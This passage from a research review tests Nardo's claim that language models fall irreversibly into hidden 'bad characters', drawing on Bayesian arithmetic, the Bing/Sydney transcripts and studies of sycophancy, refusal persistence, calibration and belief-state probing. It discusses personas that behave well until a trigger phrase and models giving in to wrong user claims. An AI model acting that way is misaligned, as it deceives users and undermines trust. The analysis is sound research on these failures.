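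Nardo makes the stronger claim that the bad character is an attractor, a state that the model will eventually fall into and not leave. In Nardo's example, a character called Bob says he hates croissants. He may mean it, or he may secretly love them and be hiding this from a tyrannical government. A sincere Bob would never praise croissants, but a pretending Bob sometimes might, so one word of praise rules out the sincere Bob for good. No amount of criticism can rule out the pretender, because he can say everything a sincere Bob would say.

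### Unequal steps without an average pull

Suppose a hidden bad character has a prior of 0.1 and misbehaves in 20% of turns, while the good character has a prior of 0.9 and never misbehaves. Ten good turns reduce the bad character's weight from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.0107, and its posterior to 0.0107 / (0.9 + 0.0107) = 0.012. One bad turn raises the posterior to 1, and no later turn can lower it.

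The risk of a bad turn falls with each good turn, because each good turn makes the bad character less likely. It starts at 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, and is only 0.24% after ten good turns, so treating the risk as constant is a mistake.

| Turns so far | Posterior for bad character if all turns were good | Chance of at least one bad turn | The same chance if the risk stayed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
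| 10 | 0.012 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 50 | below 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The chance that a conversation includes a bad turn never exceeds 0.1, the prior for the bad character, however long the conversation lasts. After ten turns, 8.9% of conversations have a posterior of 1 for the bad character, and the other 91.1% have a posterior of 0.012. These average to the prior of 0.1, as they must for a Bayesian reader when the model samples from its unaltered probabilities.

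The permanence depends on the good character never slipping. If it slips in 1% of turns, one bad turn multiplies the odds of the bad character by 0.2/0.01 = 20 and raises its posterior from 0.1 to 0.69. Each good turn then divides the odds by 0.99/0.8, or about 1.24, so about 14 good turns undo the bad one.

Nardo connects the argument to the asymmetry of the KL divergence. With these rates, the log odds move towards the truth by an average of 0.43 per turn if the speaker is the bad character, but only 0.18 if the speaker is the good one. So a reader identifies a bad character faster than a good one, but this doesn't make the speaker more likely to be bad.

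The asymmetry also doesn't depend on which character is good. Suppose a truly cruel character is never kind, while a gruff but decent one is kind in a fifth of turns. One kind act would then permanently rule out the cruel character.

### Objections and replies

Commenters on the essay objected that the bad character is certain to win only if the good one has a prior of zero. Nardo agreed that the mathematics was probably wrong and that "attractor" might be the wrong word. The revised claim was that the good character's weight grows slowly and can fall again, while the bad character's can jump to certainty in a single token and stay there. This correctly describes the unequal steps, at least when the good character never acts like the bad one.

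Another commenter defended the original conclusion by pointing out that models have limited memory. As old turns drop out of the context, the model loses the evidence they provided, so the probability of the bad character stops falling before it reaches zero. A bad turn must then happen eventually. Nardo agreed that limited memory favours bad characters, but said the switch to one isn't inevitable, because a model can also get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word endlessly.

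But a model with limited memory also forgets bad turns. Suppose it can see only the last ten turns and the original description that sets the prior. After ten good turns, the risk of a bad turn stays at 0.24% per turn, so the next one takes about 424 turns on average. The model then behaves as the bad character until it happens to produce ten good turns in a row, which takes about 42 turns on average and returns the posterior to 0.012. In this example, a model that forgets will eventually enter the bad character, but it can also leave. In the long run, a bad turn is visible about 9% of the time, the same as the share of ten-turn conversations that contain one when the model remembers everything.

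Nardo also suggested that training has already removed characters that misbehave at random, leaving only those that behave perfectly until they meet a particular phrase. If so, good turns without the phrase are no evidence against the bad character, and its posterior stays at 0.1 however many such turns there are. This is a more serious worry, but the good turns don't make the bad character more likely either, so it will misbehave in at most 10% of conversations.

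Fiction could pull a model toward bad personas if characters change. One commenter argued that characters who seem good turn out to be villains more often than villains turn good. Another replied that fiction also has many rough characters with good hearts and heroes who pose as villains. Nardo accepted that a model should allow for these but guessed that they carried little weight. If good characters in the training text became bad in 2% of turns and bad ones became good in 1%, a Bayesian reader should expect two thirds of characters to be bad in the long run, whatever its prior. The argument would then depend on how often each kind of change occurs in the text, and neither side offered counts.

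Nardo's main empirical evidence was a set of transcripts in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, became rude or rebellious and never became polite again. However, the transcripts came from a list of cases in which the chatbot had behaved badly, so they can't show how often it became rude. People may also have been less likely to save or share conversations in which it recovered.

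### Taking back a false claim

No published experiment seems to have moved a model into a persona and back out using equally strong evidence in each direction. The most thorough test of reversibility concerns factual answers. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), a simulated user argued for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question over several turns, with increasing insistence, then told the model to ignore those arguments and answer from the facts. The tests covered seven openly available models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and 500 questions from each of two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro. The table gives the average probability that four of the models assigned to the user's wrong answer.

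| Model | Benchmark | Before pressure | After pressure | After the reset request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | TruthfulQA | 0.166 | 0.897 | 0.665 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.925 | 0.726 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.096 | 0.926 | 0.107 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU-Pro | 0.081 | 0.971 | 0.343 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | TruthfulQA | 0.076 | 0.933 | 0.113 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | MMLU-Pro | 0.084 | 0.957 | 0.356 |
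| Mistral 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.105 | 0.826 | 0.352 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.915 | 0.750 |

If we convert these averages to log odds, we find that the reset undid about a third of the shift for the smallest Qwen model on MMLU-Pro and nearly all of it for the 7-billion-parameter model on TruthfulQA. Shnaidman calls the remaining shift hysteresis, a physics term for the dependence of a system's state on its history as well as on present conditions.

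When the user admitted that the earlier claim was wrong, behaviour returned to its original level in only two of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. This count may slightly understate recovery, because the test also required that the wrong answer's probability not fall much below its original level. A Bayesian reader might well lower it, since "I was wrong" is evidence against the answer. But the ordinary reset request also succeeded in only two cases, and after that request the wrong answer's probability was still 0.303 above its original level on average.

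Deleting the argument restored the original behaviour in all 14 cases. This is nearly guaranteed, since the network's weights don't change during a conversation and the remaining text is almost the same as at the start. If a model seems trapped in a persona, then, the cause has to be in its context. In the five combinations with especially large effects, removing only the most insistent turn reduced the excess probability from 0.462 to 0.408, and removing all of the user's arguments reduced it to 0.001.

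Models could leave the wrong answer when given strong evidence, even with the whole argument still in the context. When Shnaidman added a block of trusted information based on the benchmark's own answers, average accuracy rose from 0.368 to 0.929.

The user argued for the wrong answer over several turns but withdrew it in one, so these results don't show that leaving takes more evidence than entering. The models' own replies during the argument also stayed in the context, and Shnaidman acknowledges that the design can't separate their effect from the user's. The models may have been staying consistent with those replies, as Gemma did when it could see its first answer. The effect also doesn't seem specific to falsehoods. When the user argued for the correct answer instead, the models gave it an average probability of 0.755.

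### Switching personality

*Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) tests personas more directly, using models that process images as well as text. It gives a model one personality trait and then, in the same conversation, the opposite trait. The second instruction mostly worked. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, average neuroticism was 4.375 when the final instruction was to show a high level and 1.000 when it was to show a low one. The averages were 3.875 and 1.125 for extraversion, and 4.889 and 1.556 for conscientiousness.

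The new trait was generally weaker than when the model received only the second instruction, probably because the first still had some influence. A Bayesian reader should ignore the first instruction if it took the second as a replacement, but compromise between them if it thought both might apply. Bayes' rule can therefore explain either result without an attractor. If bad characters were harder to leave, the models should have had particular trouble becoming calm or conscientious after being told to be the opposite, but their scores were close to the calm and conscientious ends of the scale. This is only weak evidence against the claim, since a model that is calm and conscientious by default would return to those traits more easily.

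*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gives an agent an emotional state, stored outside the language model, that changes gradually during a dialogue. With moderate inertia, the agent recovered from a conflict after a delay, but with inertia set to 0.95, it did not recover before the dialogue ended in any trial, even though the other speaker had made peace. The programmers built in this persistence, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary model has any.

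### How hard is it to stop?

Another approach is to count how often a model starts and stops a behaviour without trying to push it either way. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Old Habits Die Hard* for refusals, wrong factual answers and sycophancy in Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B. They generated 100 conversations for each model and dataset, placing similar questions next to one another, and recorded whether each reply showed the behaviour.

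The first two columns below are averages over the three models. "Starting" means showing the behaviour after a reply that didn't, and "stopping" means not showing it after a reply that did. The third column is the increase in the probability of the behaviour when the previous reply showed it. The last column gives the same increase for Llama alone, measured by comparing replies to the same question after different previous replies.

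| Behaviour and dataset | Starting | Stopping | Effect of previous reply | Effect with question fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Sycophancy, user is right | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Wrong answer, Natural Questions | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
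| Wrong answer, TriviaQA | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Refusing an unsafe request, a desirable behaviour, was about three times as easy to start as to stop, while giving in to a user who is wrong, an undesirable one, was about seven times as easy to stop as to start. We would expect the opposite if models generally moved into bad behaviour more easily than out of it.

But these differences mostly reflect how common each behaviour is. Over a long sequence, a model must start a behaviour about as often as it stops. If it refuses three quarters of requests, it has three times as many chances to stop refusing as to start, so at each chance it must be three times as likely to start as to stop. This would also be true of a model with no memory.

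The third column removes this problem, but a run of refusals can still come from a run of similar requests. In Llama, the effect was much smaller when the question was fixed, especially for refusals, though the comparison isn't exact because the other figures are averages over three models. Simhi and colleagues found that the persistence largely disappeared when they shuffled the questions so that neighbouring ones were unrelated. If the model had inferred a cautious or careless speaker, the persistence should have continued when the subject changed.

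The most recent reply had by far the largest effect, and replies two or three turns back had smaller ones. Again, this looks more like a short-lived tendency than a persona the model can't leave.

### Bad characters or unusual ones?

Most of this evidence fits the idea that models return easily to their usual behaviour, whether that behaviour is good or bad. Gaston and Lestat are not virtuous characters, yet models playing them returned to their usual behaviour without anyone arguing against the character. If badness made a persona hard to leave, misalignment from narrow training should be especially hard to reverse, yet a small amount of harmless training data can reverse it.

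Models can also drift away from the default persona, but their position on the Assistant Axis depended largely on the latest user message. This suggests that returning to coding questions would bring them back, though Lu and colleagues did not report testing this by changing the subject.

Post-trained models usually behave well by default, so a decisive test has to separate good behaviour from default behaviour. The experimenter could use a courteous innkeeper and a surly one, who differ in pleasantness though neither is the default. A second pair, the default assistant and an equally kind pirate, would vary familiarity while holding kindness constant.

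The experimenter also has to measure evidence in log odds instead of counting messages. In the example where the good character occasionally slips, one bad turn cancels about 14 good ones. Someone who counted turns would conclude that the bad character was 14 times as hard to leave as to enter, even though the reader is perfectly Bayesian. To avoid this, the experimenter could write passages for each character and first measure how likely the model finds each passage when the speaker is named. If the surly innkeeper often pretends to be courteous, courteous passages will be weak evidence, and the experimenter will need more of them.

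The model would then read passages that favour the surly innkeeper by a total of 4 in log odds, followed by passages that favour the courteous one by 4. In another run, it would read the same passages in the opposite order. Someone else should write all the passages, so that the model's own replies don't add to the evidence. If the innkeepers start out equally likely, a Bayesian reader ends both runs with a probability of 0.5 for each.

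A model that favours recent evidence might give the surly innkeeper a probability of 0.2 when the courteous passages come last and 0.8 when they come first. This is an order effect, but the two probabilities average 0.5, so neither character is harder to leave. If the surly innkeeper is harder to leave, his average should be well above 0.5. With the assistant and the pirate, the experimenter must first subtract the assistant's initial advantage. If the assistant still had an advantage in both orders, the model would be returning to its default more than its prior justifies.

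## Does post-training change the prior or break the inference?

The assistant starts with an advantage over the pirate, mainly because of post-training, and a fair comparison has to subtract it. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training refines the model's picture of one character but otherwise leaves the model a predictor of characters. If they are right, a post-trained model should weigh evidence about a speaker much as its base model does. But post-training could also change what the model expects each character to say, or turn its probabilities into something other than predictions.

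### Three hypotheses

Suppose a base model predicts the clinical term exactly as the Bayesian reader does, and developers then post-train it to talk like a layperson. Post-training might lower the prior for a physician from 0.2 to 0.02. Or it might leave the prior alone and change the likelihoods, for example by exaggerating how physicians talk, so that they use the term in 90% of messages instead of 60%.

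Or training might reward the model for predicting the next message correctly. After one message with the term, the next has a 40% chance of containing it. A model that includes the term 40% of the time is right 52% of the time, but one that always leaves it out is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore favours always choosing the more likely message.

The table gives the probability that each model puts the term in the next message.

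| Messages so far, all with the term | Base model | Lower prior for physician | Exaggerated physician | Rewarded for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 1 |

With the lower prior, each message still adds 1.79 to the log odds of a physician, so the model needs more evidence but responds to it normally. With the exaggerated physician, each message adds 2.20. Both models update coherently by Bayes' rule. The rewarded model's probabilities don't match any mixture of the two writers, but they switch from 0 to 1 exactly when the evidence makes the term more likely than not, so its inference could be perfect even though its output would fail a calibration test.

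The three possibilities shade into one another. Many training methods give each text $x$ a reward $r(x)$ but penalise the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

$$p_{\text{post}}(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reward in place of a log-likelihood. If the reward depended only on who was speaking, training would change only the prior. But graders see only text, so they also reward particular wordings. When the penalty is weak, the model ends up close to the last column.

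### Calibration before and after

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. The best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training dates from the time of GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that post-training damaged calibration even when accuracy improved.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why post-training can harm calibration. If a base model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, it could reduce its prediction error just by lowering its confidence. Training on prediction should lead to this easy improvement, provided the network can estimate, before answering, how likely it is to give each answer. Training on reward provides no such incentive. Nakkiran and colleagues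 sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, in over 650 evaluations. Base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, while many post-trained models were overconfident.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of training from the effect of the chat format. They gave six pairs of models multiple-choice exam questions and measured the average gap, in percentage points, between the probability a model gave an option and how often options given that probability were correct.

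| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

On average, post-training added 13.1 points to the gap, and the chat format added another 2.7. If post-training had only taught the models to expect the assistant in a chat, they should have been almost as well calibrated as the base models in plain text.

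A stronger prior for the assistant might also apply outside chats, but it would not easily explain the overconfidence. Suppose the model assigns option B a 70% chance of being correct. Even if it is certain that the speaker is an infallible expert, it should predict that the expert will say B with probability 0.7, because the expert will say B only if B is correct. A change of speaker can raise that probability only if the new speaker always gives the answer the model rates most likely to be correct. Post-training may well have created such a character. The model's probabilities would then be good predictions of what the assistant will say, even though they are bad estimates of what is true. Poor calibration therefore can't show whether post-training changed the likelihoods or stopped the model from predicting a speaker at all.

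Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained further to predict example replies, and one then trained on preferences between replies. Only the last was badly miscalibrated, as we would expect if reward were the cause. However, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that training on example replies alone also produced overconfidence on exam questions. It suggests that this overconfidence arises because the examples differ too much from the test questions.

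Post-training can worsen a model's calibration on one task and improve it on another. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that the calibration error of Qwen2.5 7B on a hard set of exam questions rose from 0.06 to 0.45 after post-training, and that all seven pairs of base and post-trained models it tested got worse. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports that the same pair's error fell from 0.173 to 0.066 on the task of sorting users' requests by purpose. Three of its eight pairs improved. So post-training often, but not always, harms calibration in recent open models.

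### Variety, sensitivity and consistency

Calibration on exam questions is weak evidence about personas, and matched comparisons of persona variety before and after post-training seem to be lacking. Researchers have reported that post-training narrows the range of what models write, but less varied text could come from fewer characters or from the same characters with more predictable habits. To tell these apart, an experimenter could sample many openings from both versions of a model, first without specifying a speaker and then with a named one. A stronger prior for the assistant should reduce variety only when no speaker is named.

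Post-trained models seem to keep their knowledge of how people vary. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of knowledge about real populations, found that the post-trained version scored at least as well as the base version in every model family where it could compare the two. But that knowledge might not affect what a model writes when nobody asks about populations.

The best evidence on sensitivity comes from Arora and colleagues, who fitted scaling laws to persona questionnaires and estimated a much lower learning efficiency for the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B than for the base model. A change of prior alone would have delayed the learning curve without changing the efficiency. Post-training could still have changed the likelihoods, because the fits can't fully separate that change from a lower efficiency.

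There is less evidence on consistency. Falck and colleagues suggested that instruction tuning might have worsened their martingale results. The clearest matched comparison is Armstrong's, in which post-training made an inserted "Yes" less likely to lead to another "Yes" in all three pairs. The proportions moved towards one half, which suggests that the effect of one answer on the next became less uniform, but this doesn't show whether the effect became less accurate.

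Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found another inconsistency in post-trained models. They placed each of a question's four options in either the assistant's reply or the user's message, then asked the model whether it was correct. On average, the models gave "true" a probability 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's reply. An answer's position carried no information about whether it was correct, because the experimenters had inserted every answer, including the three wrong ones. Trusting the assistant's answers more could be reasonable if a reliable assistant had written them.

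### Twenty-three judges and twenty-two writers

If the assistant has a special place in a post-trained model, it should affect how other characters judge text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) tested this on the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. It then read the summaries under each persona, and also as the ordinary assistant, and answered whether "Me" or "Someone else" had written them.

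On average, a persona claimed its own summaries with probability 0.78. The assistant claimed the librarian's summaries with probability 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05. Judgements between other characters were often lopsided. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with probability 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with 0.30. The dragon claimed the poet's with 0.96, and the poet claimed the dragon's with 0.18.

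This asymmetry is consistent with Bayes' rule because the two likelihoods can differ greatly. A pirate might boast like a dragon, but a dragon would be unlikely to talk about rigging.

To explain the assistant's judgements, G. used entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. For text written by persona $p$, the entropy gap is

$$\Delta H_p = H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_p) - H_p(\text{text}_p)$$

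where $H_{\text{Asst}}$ is the average entropy when the model reads the text as the assistant, and $H_p$ the average when it reads as $p$. The larger the gap, the less often the assistant claimed the text. The correlation was −0.88 on an initial panel of ten personas and −0.81 on all 22. Low entropy alone isn't enough for a claim, since the assistant disowned famous passages that it could predict almost word for word.

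For a judge $e$ other than the assistant, the obvious extension compares the judge's entropy with the writer's. This worked for the professor and the librarian but failed for distinctive judges such as the pirate. For those, the best predictor compared the judge with the assistant, even though the assistant had neither written nor judged the text:

$$\Delta H_A = H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_g) - H_e(\text{text}_g)$$

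Here $g$ is the writer. G. tried other personas in the assistant's place. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the assistant ranked in the top three of 23 candidates. For judges that resembled the assistant, it ranked between 15th and 22nd. When G. used these results to predict the claims of a judge left out of the analysis, the predictions had a 0.47 correlation with the actual claims, so much of the pattern remains unexplained.

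G. suggests that the model performs a Bayesian test between two hypotheses, "I wrote this" and "the assistant wrote this", but calls this reading speculative. On this view, the model can always access the assistant as its default and can access the current persona through the prompt, but it has no similar access to the real writer.

A strong prior for the assistant would not produce this behaviour in an otherwise normal Bayesian reader. If the dragon predicts its own 30-token summary better than the assistant does by 0.5 nats per token, the summary favours the dragon by a factor of about three million. A prior of one in a thousand for the dragon would hardly change the conclusion. A reader that still considers only itself and the assistant as possible writers has left the true writer out of its hypotheses, which is a larger change than lowering that writer's prior.

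The entropy measurements also don't amount to a likelihood test. Entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions are, while likelihood depends on the probability the model gave to the words that actually appeared. A model that confidently predicts the wrong word has low entropy and low likelihood. G. didn't repeat the experiment on the base model either, so it can't show that post-training gave the assistant its special role.

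### Surprise that fades

G. also reports what looks like a post-trained model revising its inference about who is speaking. G. prompted Llama to play a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, and asked each character a question about looking at the stars. G. then measured the model's surprisal at each token of the answers (minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token), once under the original prompt and once under a prompt describing a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprisal was two to three times as high under the assistant prompt. The difference shrank over several dozen tokens and was much smaller by token 80.

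A Bayesian reader who began with a strong prior for the assistant would show this pattern as evidence for a pirate accumulated. But G. plotted the average surprise over all tokens so far, which shrinks any early difference as the text gets longer. Suppose every token has a surprise of 1 nat under either prompt, except that the assistant prompt adds a total of 20 nats over the first five tokens. The ratio of the averages is 2 after 20 tokens and 1.25 after 80, even though the surprise per token is the same under both prompts after the fifth token.

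Copying could also reduce the surprise, since a passage that has already mentioned the sea and the crew makes more nautical words likely regardless of who is speaking. A test with three roles and one question can't separate these explanations. Plotting the surprise token by token would show when it changes, and running the same passages through the base model would show whether the base model starts with less surprise and then updates at the same rate.

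### Teaching a model to update

Post-training can also improve inference if developers choose the right examples. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model chose one of three flights and was then told which one the user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each of the 624 users had fixed preferences, which the model had to infer from the user's choices.

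An exact Bayesian program chose the user's favourite 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most of the language models hardly improved after the first round. Qiu and colleagues then trained three of them on 6,240 conversations. One version of the training taught the models to imitate an oracle that always recommended the user's favourite, and the other taught them to imitate the Bayesian program, including its early mistakes. They trained the models only on flights but also tested them on hotels and real shopping products.

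| Model and training | Flights, round 1 | Flights, round 5 | Hotels, round 5 | Shopping, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Oracle | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Bayesian | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 36% | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Oracle | 48% | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| Bayesian | 57% | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 37% | 37% | 36% | 43% |
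| Oracle | 43% | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| Bayesian | 55% | 68% | 59% | 69% |

Training on educated guesses worked better than training on correct answers, probably because the early rounds didn't give enough information to work out the oracle's answers. The mistakes in the guesses don't explain the advantage on their own. When Qiu and colleagues made the oracle recommend a random wrong flight 40% of the time, Gemma trained on its choices reached only 45% accuracy.

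With real people as users, the original models did well from the start but didn't improve over the rounds. Their prior was useful because people tend to prefer cheaper flights, but the models barely updated it.

### A missing skill or an unused one?

Ordinary post-training doesn't seem to have destroyed an ability that the base models had. Qiu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma the earlier rounds as examples, and it chose correctly 36% of the time, the same as the post-trained version in that format. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time. The results for Llama and Qwen were similar.

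Gemma and Llama could infer more from the user's choices than their recommendations reflected. When the researchers asked the original Gemma to rate the user's preferences and calculated the best flight from its ratings, accuracy rose from 37% to 48%. Llama's rose from 38% to 47%, though Qwen's fell slightly.

But the models also had trouble turning preferences into a choice. Even when the prompt described the Bayesian program's estimate of the user's preferences, Gemma's recommendations were right only 38% of the time. Training Gemma just to state the preferences raised the accuracy of choices calculated from its ratings to 79%, but the accuracy of its own recommendations rose only to 55%. So inferring a user's preferences and acting on them are partly separate skills, and training has to connect them.

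Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the same models' activations. They found almost no trace of the correct beliefs in the original Gemma, but clear traces after either kind of training. When they fed the decoded beliefs into an exact calculation, agreement with the Bayesian program rose from 69% to 78% for the oracle-trained model, but only from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained one. The Bayesian-trained model was therefore already using nearly all the information it had, while the oracle-trained model was not.

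The original model's ratings suggest that it had the skill, even though this result makes it look as if it didn't. Both results could be explained if the network works out a preference from the conversation only when someone asks about it. The fairly small amount of training and the transfer to shopping also suggest that Bayesian teaching built on abilities the models already had.

The flight task may still not teach what persona inference requires. Simulated users always choose their favourite flight, so each choice has a likelihood of one or zero under any set of preferences, and the Bayesian program only has to eliminate the sets that don't fit. The trained Gemma was less rigid than the program it learned from, and outperformed it when users picked a flight other than their favourite 10 to 60% of the time. But clues about a speaker usually make a persona more or less likely without ruling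 it out, and a model could master the flight task and still adjust its odds by the wrong amount after one clinical term.

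## What do models' internal activations show?

Correct output can't show that a network infers a speaker, because the network could produce the same probabilities another way. If the network does compute a posterior probability for the physician, its activations must contain a quantity that meets three requirements.

1. An experimenter can read it from the activations.
2. It moves by the right amount with the evidence, from 0.2 to 0.6 to 0.9 as clinical terms arrive.
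3. Altering it changes the predictions to match. If the experimenter resets it to 0.2 after three messages with the term, the probability of another term should fall from 0.59 to 0.20, and the probability of night work from 0.49 to 0.14.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

The right amount is easiest to check in artificial languages, where researchers can calculate the correct posterior. They often use a hidden Markov process, which moves between hidden states according to fixed probabilities and emits a symbol at each step. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that cycles endlessly through a 0, a 1 and a random digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point has to work out where in the cycle the process is.

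| Digits seen | Next digit is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Three probabilities that add up to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner means certainty about one state. The rows of the table are the centre, a corner and the middle of an edge. All three points predict the next digit equally well, but give different predictions for the digit after it.

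Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a different three-state process, whose possible posteriors form a fractal in the triangle. They used linear regression to predict the correct posterior for each text from the network's 64 final activations, and the predicted points reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the posteriors among the texts, the predicted points clustered at the centre.

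In another process, many different posteriors gave the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between posteriors explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's activations, compared with 31% for distances between next-symbol predictions. So the activations contained more information than the next-symbol prediction, although the full pattern of posteriors appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

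These percentages are R² values, which measure the share of variation that a regression explains. R² can be high even when updates are the wrong size. The earlier reader moves only half as far in log odds as Bayes' rule requires, yet a linear regression from this reader's posteriors to the correct ones has an R² of 0.93 over the first three messages with the term, because the regression can rescale the reader's posteriors. The match to the fractal is better evidence about the size of updates, since half-sized updates would bend the figure as well as shrink it. But neither result shows that the network uses the posterior.

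### How attention changes the arithmetic

Bayes' rule works as a chain, in which each posterior becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. Attention instead gathers information from all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention in small one-layer transformers starts from the prior and adds a separate correction for each token, as if that token were the only evidence:

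$$P(z) + \sum_i \big[P(z \mid x_i) - P(z)\big]$$

In the physician example, each message with the term would add 0.4, giving 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 after one, two and three such messages. The correct posteriors are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.98, and 1.4 can't be a probability. The layer after attention then converts these sums into values close to the correct posteriors. An experimenter could therefore find a posterior after that layer but only the sums before it.

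Piotrowski and colleagues also predicted how attention should fade with distance. For one process, each step further back should multiply a token's influence by 0.55, and the trained network's attention followed this pattern. For processes whose states change more often, the theory predicts that a token's effect reverses sign with each step back. A single attention head can't produce this reversal because attention weights are never negative. Networks with one head performed worse on these processes, and adding a second head produced the predicted solution. This is good evidence that the theory describes the mechanism, at least for tiny networks trained on one family of processes.

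A network could combine independent messages by adding up log odds. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) found something similar, an internal coordinate that represents which way the evidence points and a later step that multiplies it by the number of observations. This counting mechanism didn't fully carry over to a context held out from the supervised training, where one observation moved the log odds by the correct amount but two moved them by less than twice as much.

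### From artificial sequences to ordinary models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for posteriors in six language models that had not been trained on hidden Markov processes, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the models 20,000-letter sequences from 40 such processes. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear probe (a simple regression trained to read a quantity from activations) recovered the correct posterior with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process.

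They then replaced the relevant part of the activations at the last ten letters with the values for a different posterior. The models' predictions generally shifted to match it. Inserting a random posterior didn't move the predictions towards the same target. This is the most complete evidence that an ordinary language model can meet all three requirements.

The experiments by Balcells and colleagues have several limits. They chose processes that the models could predict well. Their probes also recovered a surprising amount of apparent structure from sequences in which each letter depended on at most the previous one. Every posterior they inserted implies a next-letter prediction, so they can't rule out that this prediction alone caused the shift. The hidden states also weren't characters, and the models needed thousands of letters to learn each process, whereas a persona has to emerge from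 a few sentences.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it is still an open question whether models represent the hidden variables of natural language in the same way. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer to answering it. Jerpelea had Gemma 2 2B write ordinary text while he steered it along one of eight unrelated directions. He arranged the directions in a ring, with a 5% chance at each token of switching to a neighbouring one. Because he controlled the steering, he could calculate the exact posterior for the active direction at every token.

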